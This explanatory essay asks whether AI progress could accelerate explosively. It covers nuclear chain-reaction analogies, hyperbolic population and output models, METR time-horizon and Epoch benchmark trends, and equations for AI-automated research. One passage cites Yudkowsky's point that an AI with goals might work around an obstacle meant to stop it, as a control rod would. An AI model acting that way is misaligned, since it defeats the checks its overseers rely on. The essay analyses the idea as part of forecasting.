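The difference between prompt and delayed neutrons also has a counterpart in AI. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Chip factories, long training runs and human review slow this reinvestment, as delayed neutrons slow the reaction in a reactor, but they would stop limiting growth if software improvements could sustain it on their own.

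Like the physical processes, AI progress could end through depletion, when developers use up the easier ideas or the available data. It could also end through disruption, for instance if a war cut off the chip supply or governments shut projects down. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such limits don't make a process safe, since a supernova is dangerous even though it can't get infinitely hot. The Hiroshima bomb supports this point. But the supplement goes too far when it says only a 0.65% margin separates a useful reactor from one that explodes. A nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass of highly enriched material, and a prompt-critical pile like Fermi's would be more likely to burn or melt.

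One reader of the 2008 post objected that the story of the pile fits Yudkowsky's opponent, Hanson, better, because Fermi had a tested theory that predicted what would happen at a particular layer, and Hanson was the one forecasting from a model. Another reader replied that Hanson's model was nothing like Fermi's, since it drew a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. The supplement treats the lack of a good model as a warning, since nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his pile. But this lack leaves the value of k for AI unknown and gives no reason to think it is high.

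Nuclear weapons were also a sudden jump in the history of explosives. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Grace attributes the jump mainly to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between, and sees no obvious parallel in AI. The jump is separate from the speed of a chain reaction inside a pile, and it is not evidence that AI will advance as suddenly.

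Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he did not intend to argue by analogy, and he named one way the comparison fails. Uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, but an AI with goals might work around an obstacle, and so might a company afraid of falling behind its rivals.

The most important difference between a nuclear chain reaction and AI research is that neutrons in the 81st generation are no better at splitting atoms than those in the first, and until the core expands, each nucleus is as easy to split as the last. In research, better AI may find improvements faster, while the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and suggested looking for an average multiplication factor instead. But an average over past cycles predicts the next ones only if the gain is steady. Thermal runaway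 is a closer match in this respect, since its speed depends on the temperature already reached. Chemists can measure that dependence in the laboratory in advance, whereas AI researchers have to estimate the equivalent from past progress.

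## What do population and economic history show about accelerating growth?

For most of history, the human population grew faster the larger it became. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. One formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

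N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula is a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of almost exactly 2, so the growth rate was proportional to the number of people. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which the team gave as Friday 13 November 2026. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster was using the equation to get people's attention and did not really expect an infinite population.

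In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 1.79 × 10¹¹ by that gives 2.8 billion people. The table repeats the calculation for later years.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

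The real population stayed ahead of the equation for more than thirty years. Umpleby's list of replies to the paper includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, whereas in the equation it keeps rising. By 1968 the population was so far ahead that the curve took about another 25 years to overtake it, so anyone watching only the total would have noticed the break that much later. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people.

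### Why a larger population grew faster

The economist Michael Kremer explained the hyperbola with a short model. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with output, Y, which depends on the level of technology, A, and the number of people, N. Land is fixed:

Y = A × N^α, with α less than 1

Because α is below 1, each extra person adds less than the one before, and income per head falls as the population grows.

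Thomas Malthus argued that when people have more than they need to get by, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per head returns to its old level. Better technology therefore eventually supports more people instead of making them richer. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The last step is that more people have more ideas. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention also costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Technology then grows at a rate of gN, where g is the research productivity of one person. Putting the steps together gives

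dN/dt = [g/(1 − α)] × N²

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, as in the doomsday equation. If ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, growth is still hyperbolic, with an exponent of about 1.67.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth was below 0.001% a year before farming, about 0.04% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. This pattern fits the model, but it would also fit any other account in which growth sped up as population rose.

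Kremer's second test compares regions that were cut off from each other by rising seas when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the highest population density, at 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas ranked second on both, with a density of 0.36, and mainland Australia third, with 0.026. Tasmania had a similar density to Australia on better land, but its people lacked boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, everyone had died out. Kremer puts the odds that the technology of the four inhabited regions would rank in order of their size by chance at 1 in 24.

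Five cases are weak evidence, especially since large regions also have more kinds of crops and animals to domesticate. And when Kremer fitted the simplest version of the model to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, only about a sixth of the real figure. But the isolated regions are still some evidence against the idea that technology would have sped up at the same pace everywhere regardless of population.

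### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's full model also explains why hyperbolic population growth ended. People can have only so many children, which limits how fast a population can grow. While technology improved slowly, population kept up with it and incomes stayed near subsistence. As technology sped up, population growth fell behind and people became richer.

At low incomes, people who got richer had more surviving children. At higher incomes they chose to have fewer, partly because their time had become more valuable and their children spent longer in education. Birth rates fell, and extra output then raised living standards instead of population. In Kremer's account, the acceleration ended because it had made people rich enough to choose smaller families, whereas the doomsday paper had presented a choice between birth control and overcrowding.

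Output per head in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. In the blog post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that one theory can explain both this steadiness and the earlier acceleration. If new ideas take more and more effort to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth exponential. The theory therefore predicts no acceleration since 1880. But if more output leads to more people, it predicts growth faster than exponential.

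Modern growth may even be slower than exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. That corresponds to a feedback exponent of 0, far below Kremer's 2. Their result is a reason not to assume that economies naturally accelerate, though it comes mostly from a time when higher output no longer leads to larger populations.

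### A hyperbola or a few exponentials?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson instead models two million years of world output as a few phases of steady exponential growth. He tried adding four exponentials together, but he prefers a version with three, in which the switch from one to the next can be sudden or gradual.

| Phase | Doubling time, four exponentials | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest from |
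|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the preferred version, farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the phase before. Another jump of that size would make world output double every one to three weeks. (The abstract of another version of Hanson's paper gives a doubling time of days.) Hanson thought this could happen within a century, possibly once computers replace most human labour.

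Both versions fit the data with an average error below 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the exponentials' advantage, because they have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three. The forecasts are also weak because they extrapolate from only two or three earlier jumps. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is slower than either version implied.

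Roodman came back to the hyperbola and added chance. A plague or a lucky invention changes how many people are around to invent things, so its effects build up over centuries. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled this with the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. In his model the growth rate of world output Y is roughly

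sY^B + δ + random shocks

where s and δ are constants. The feedback exponent is 1 + B. Fitted to output since 10,000 BC, B came out at 0.55, for an exponent of 1.55.

Roodman then used the model to simulate history thousands of times. When the runs started in 10,000 BC, output reached infinity by 1527 in half of them, and in a sample of twenty runs, one reached it by 3000 BC. When they started from actual output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Including estimates from a million years ago moved the median to 2041 or 2060, depending on how he treated the years since 1950. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure is valid only if the equation is right, so it is very little evidence of how likely an explosion is.

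Roodman's equation fits parts of the historical record poorly, which is good reason to doubt it. His hyperbola has output growing at about 6.4% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged under 4% since 2000. When he fitted the model only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. The next two data points were also surprisingly high, and every one since 1990 was surprisingly low. Random shocks shouldn't produce runs like these. The Industrial Revolution looks like a real break, and the recent slowdown may be another.

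### How reliable are the ancient figures?

All these curves rely on numbers that nobody measured. Roodman's figure for output in 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. He cites error margins for early population of 100% in 10,000 BC and 75% in the year 1. Different sets of estimates often agree, mainly because scholars have copied and adjusted each other's. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all used figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted half-jokingly that they had occasionally made numbers up.

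Mistakes in such data can go uncorrected for decades. Hanson took his estimate of about half a million humans alive 750,000 years ago from a 1984 paper. Roodman redid that paper's multiplication and got 9.65 million.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel criticizes the case for hyperbolic growth largely because the data are poor. He thinks growth before modern times may not have followed any simple curve. He also points to radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions, which fits distinct revolutions better than smooth acceleration. In his view, Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth has risen over time, which was already well known.

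Roodman replied that this was too harsh, because Kremer had also checked whether the model's errors looked random. But he accepted that growth may well have sped up in episodes, and that with data this bad, we might not learn more from sophisticated mathematics than from informal argument. Paul Christiano defended the hyperbola as the simpler model. A model with several exponentials has more numbers to set, so any particular version starts out less probable and has to fit the data better to make up for that.

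Roodman's median date stays between 2043 and 2050 when the early figures are varied within their error margins. So the date isn't very sensitive to these errors if growth is hyperbolic. But the data can't establish that it is, because with only a handful of observations before the year 1, two or three jumps and some noise look much like a smooth hyperbola.

Choosing Hanson's model wouldn't rule out an explosion either. Roodman points out that if each phase is a hundred times faster than the last, the phases converge on a date. If the next phase doubled output every two weeks and lasted for nine doublings, it would be over in about four months, and the one after it in about 30 hours. Physical limits would intervene, but both models allow for another acceleration, even though the historical data can't identify its cause.

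### Could AI restore the loop?

AI could restart accelerating growth by restoring the link between economic output and the supply of labour. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that over the past 10,000 years labour could accumulate alongside capital and technology, because more output supported more people. Falling birth rates ended that. If AI systems and robots could do the work people do, companies could again use output to increase labour, by buying more machines.

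Machines currently need people to work with them, so adding machines without adding workers yields diminishing returns. If capital accounts for a third of output, as economists often assume, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%. If machines could do every job, doubling them would double output.

Suppose £100 of AI systems and robots produces £50 of output a year and their owners reinvest £10. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows by 10% a year, even without new ideas. If better technology doubles the machines' output to £100 a year, reinvesting the same share gives 20% growth. If some of the machines do research, technology keeps improving as their number grows, so the growth rate keeps rising. Reinvestment alone makes growth faster but still exponential, while adding research can make it hyperbolic.

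Roodman gives a starker example, starting with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. Reinvestment gives two units of each after a generation. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. The next generation adds four more units of each, making six, and output is 6 × 6 = 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold. The example generously assumes that a unit of technology always requires the same investment. If ideas get harder to find, the acceleration is weaker and may disappear.

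Replacing human labour with machines would also remove a biological limit on economic growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that an economy that relies on human labour would need radical changes in fertility to double much faster than every 10 to 20 years, but that this might not hold if machine intelligence can replace people. Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months, which is faster than any human population could double.

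But the argument works only if AI replaces labour very broadly. An AI that writes software can't restore the loop by itself if people still have to build the chip factories and power stations that the next generation of AI depends on. The human loop covered the whole economy because people both invented new technology and grew the food.

### What economists make of the argument

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review economists' models and separate the same two effects. AI may let capital "self-replicate" by doing the work that produces more machines, and "self-improve" by doing research. Self-replication generally raises growth and lowers workers' share of income. Self-improvement raises growth further. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably have both effects.

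*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives three reasons to think AI automation could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. An AI workforce can be scaled up with investment, it could expand very quickly, and a rapid wave of automation would raise output sharply even if it happened only once. Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

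William Nordhaus looked for signs of a growth explosion in economic statistics. In the model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), growth in computing eventually speeds up growth across the whole economy if information technology can replace other inputs easily enough. Signs of this should appear in advance, such as faster productivity growth and a rise towards 100% in the share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Productivity growth had been slowing, and capital's share of income had risen far too slowly to suggest an explosion within a few decades.

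These tests were reasonable evidence against the view that an economic singularity was already close. They are less informative now, because Nordhaus's data come from before AI systems could do much of anyone's job. Output statistics like these would also show an acceleration inside AI companies only after a delay.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the possibility of an explosion seriously in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks AI will probably be the most important technology ever developed, and that growth could change fundamentally if machines can do every task more cheaply than people. But he thinks the change will take longer than many in the AI industry expect, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will hold back the rest.

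## What shape has AI progress had so far?

Researchers can measure AI systems directly, without waiting for their effects to reach the economy. They track the length of the tasks AI can complete, its scores across many tests, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. None of these trends has levelled off, and both task length and test scores began rising faster around 2024. The shape of this progress is harder to determine because it depends on the units used.

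### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, spotting which of four files is a script, takes three seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

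METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The time horizon h is the task length at which the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This S-curve relates success to task length and doesn't show whether progress levels off over the years. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, about the usual ratio in the original study. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model should complete about 20% of five-hour tasks.

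According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate is therefore an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower.

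| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. It has since grown faster, doubling 2.7 times in under ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, or once every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the same doubling time for METR's November 2026 update. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with about 3.4-fold before. METR changed its tasks during this period, but when it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026).

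The trend is more reliable than any single figure in the table. If METR picked tasks that suit AI, every model's horizon is overstated, but the doubling time hardly changes. The absolute figures also depend on who is timed doing the tasks. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, so a "two-hour" task might take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

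Reliability also lags behind capability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord calculated that AI would succeed at tasks of a given length 80% of the time about 14 months after it succeeded half the time, if the length of tasks it could complete doubled every seven months. Opus 4.6 had a wider gap than earlier models, with early estimates of a 50% success rate on 14-hour tasks and an 80% success rate on one-hour tasks.

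### Why METR's tests are running out of room

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs many tasks on both sides of that point. According to a February 2026 METR progress report, the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and the longest took 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that when Opus 4.6 got near the top of that range, the best estimate of its 50% point was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that researchers had often guessed the human times for the longest tasks instead of measuring them.

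Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that fitting one curve to all the tasks can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

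Longer tasks are slow to build, since timing people on a month-long task takes each of them a month, but METR published a new set in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore covers work that a computer can check, which is also the work that developers can most easily train AI to do. It is still unclear how far the trend extends to choosing a research direction, which is important for self-improvement.

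### One score from many tests

Most tests of AI (known as benchmarks) are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking tests that some of the same models have taken. Epoch AI started from 1,324 scores, achieved by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted them with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. The formula contains no dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily.

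Yet capability at the frontier rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Two lines fit slightly better, with a slope of 0.35 before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. Epoch now publishes the index on a different scale. On that scale, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without "reasoning". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. One of the first, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 137 in September 2024. Two years at 14 points a year would bring the frontier to 165, and Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On this index, progress since 2024 has been faster than before but has not sped up further.

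The choice of tests can change the answer. Lee's breakdown puts GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model looked roughly on trend on Epoch's index. On Anthropic's own version, which probably contains more coding, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate doesn't show whether AI caused the speedup. The two findings can both be right, because a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier.

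### Efficiency estimates

Epoch's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year comes from the same capability scores. It assumes that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b reflects the quality of the methods. Within a family of models that a company built in the same way, b stays the same, so comparing large and small members gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

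The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k, which is calculated from only twelve models. The oldest Llama family implies a factor of 5, the second a factor of 4 and the third a factor of 20. With margins of error, the factor could be anywhere from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Epoch also had to assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small models as in large ones.

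Efficiency is the closest of the three series to the quantity A in equations of self-improvement, but this estimate is little help in determining the shape of progress because it is an average rate over several years. A feedback loop would change that rate over time, and with a range of 1 to 50, even a doubling would be easy to miss.

### The same progress on different scales

The equation for efficiency also explains why the capability index has risen in such a straight line. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, exponential growth in compute and efficiency raises the index by the same amount each year. Elo points and winning odds in chess are related in the same way. A program that gains 50 points every year improves its odds against an opponent of fixed strength by a third every year.

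Lewis argues that the two best-known charts of AI progress likewise show the same progress on different vertical scales. Epoch's conversion supports this, giving a model's time horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58). A steady rise in C of 0.55 a year therefore makes the horizon grow 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. METR's raw data show the same pattern, with each additional 6% of tasks completed corresponding to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

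Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons comes from the human completion times used to measure them. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so even steady gains in AI ability would produce exponentially longer horizons. Treating the length of a horizon as a direct measure of ability would also have the strange implication that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from 293 to 719 minutes, was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

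This is a good reason not to treat hours as a measure of intelligence. It is a weaker reason not to use them to measure how much work people can hand over, because a model that can finish 12-hour jobs can do much more of that work than one limited to five-hour jobs.

The choice of scale changes the feedback exponent too. If A grows exponentially, its exponent is 1, but the logarithm of A grows linearly and has an exponent of 0. Anyone who reads the exponent off a chart of "capability" therefore has to justify the units first. Growth to infinity by a certain date depends less on the scale, because if a quantity became infinite on that date, its logarithm would too.

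Revenue has natural units and, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't depend on a test someone designed. Todd's figures for frontier AI companies, which leave out Google's Gemini, show revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That curve bends upwards on a logarithmic plot, but this can happen without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the sum of two exponentials with different growth rates always bends upwards on such a plot, because the faster one makes up more and more of the total. For example, if one company earns $8 billion and grows at a constant 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $2 billion and grows at a constant tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

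### Was the bend in 2024 real?

Changing the scale can turn a straight line into a smooth curve, but it can produce a sudden bend only if the scale is flawed at exactly the level models had reached. Lewis thinks there may be such a flaw. METR's task set combines very short tasks with longer ones, which probably separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, and the bend comes at about the point where models moved beyond the short tasks. Epoch's index has a similar change in content, because its benchmarks from 2024 onwards lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If these changes produced the bends, the two series share a distortion and don't confirm each other.

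Epoch's method is also prone to false alarms. In simulations it usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it indicated an acceleration in 38% of the runs that had none.

But the join can explain only part of the change in METR's series. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was still about 20% faster than the full trend since 2019. Growth with a doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as that trend. Developers also introduced reasoning models in 2024, an independent reason to expect a jump. It seems most likely that progress did accelerate, but somewhat less than the tests indicate.

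### Full marks and S-curves

A percentage score can't rise above 100%, so progress on any single benchmark has to level off. Under Epoch's formula, a model whose capability rises by one unit a month would score 0.7% on a benchmark with α = 1 five months before its capability matches the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.3% five months after. Most of the rise, from 18% to 82%, comes in the middle three months. The score follows an S-curve even though capability rises at a constant rate.

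ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, the foundation's staff verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. A chart of the best score in the adapted set-up will now stay flat, however much later models improve.

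The same effect occurs at the bottom of the scale. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on a test of research mathematics, though GPT-2 was much better. Benchmark scores can therefore stay flat for years and then rise suddenly, even if models improve throughout.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

A real ceiling on ability is much harder to detect than a saturated benchmark. Early on, a logistic curve falls below the exponential by about the fraction of its ceiling it has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is only about 1% lower. The next table uses the earlier example, which starts at 1 with k = 0.7 a year and a ceiling of 1,000, and adds two higher ceilings.

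| Ceiling (K) | Shortfall at year 5 | Shortfall at year 8 | Half the exponential by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 21% | year 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | year 13.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | year 16.4 |

Someone who can measure A only to within a factor of two can't be sure the curve is bending until it is about halfway to its ceiling. A ceiling ten times higher would have delayed the bend by only 3.3 years, or by one year for time horizons that double every 3.6 months.

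A blogger writing as akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and got a ceiling of about 17 days (some 400 hours). The longest horizon measured by then was 14.5 hours, less than 4% of the ceiling. At that point, a logistic curve would have been less than 4% below an exponential, a gap too small to detect when the measurement uncertainty was more than tenfold. The blogger interpreted the ceiling as a possible limit of the task set rather than of AI, but even that reads too much into the fit, because no task in the set was longer than 30 hours.

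METR refuses to fit S-curves to its data. It argues that growth has not slowed, and that with only the left-hand side of the curve, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It also tried fitting straight lines and hyperbolas to the models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better. That result is less convincing now that the doubling time has shortened, and some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow to infinity.

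The lack of a bend in the trend so far makes a ceiling just above present abilities unlikely, at least for tasks whose results can be checked. But the trend fits a ceiling a hundred times higher and no ceiling at all equally well.

### How forecasts have fared

Extending past trends has mostly produced forecasts that were too low. Epoch calculated that a straight line fitted to its capability scores in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Kwa and colleagues' trend, continued from o3, implies a horizon of about 13 hours in November 2026, roughly a third of a working week. They expected AI to reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach one month in mid-2027.

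In January 2026 Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. A working week is at the top of the forecast range, though METR's newer tasks make the comparison approximate.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached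 $100 billion by July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

This record counts against predictions of a plateau in 2025 or 2026. It is less useful as a guide to what comes next, because the forecasts all cover the same short period, so one unexpected improvement could make most of them too low at once.

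Forecasts of how AI would perform in real work, by contrast, may have been too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

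Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks people give AI may be impossible. If more than one task in five is impossible at every length, no model can have an 80% horizon, however capable it is. The extrapolated figures are also converted from ECI scores, and METR had few tasks of those lengths to check them against.

Even so, a gap of this size is hard to explain away entirely, and it fits METR's finding that AI does worse on messy work. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay any milestone by five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace. If it kept widening, that would mean AI is improving more slowly at real research than at tests. Naam reports that the gap with OpenAI's figures widened between June and October 2026, but four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

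## When does AI research on AI speed itself up?

People did most of the research behind the trends so far. To work out what changes when AI systems take over the work, economists start with an equation for how research effort turns into progress, then assume that AI supplies the effort.

### An equation for research

The equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

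dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The result depends mainly on the two exponents.

λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 52% faster, because 2^0.6 is 1.52. A company can double its output by building a second, identical factory, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

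β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises A by the same percentage every year, however far it has already come. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. Earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, but researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, and β reflects the balance between the two.

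Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the numerator stays the same while the denominator grows, so growth slows whenever β is above 0. At β = 0.4, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, A grows 36-fold in ten years, compared with 1,024-fold if it doubled every year.

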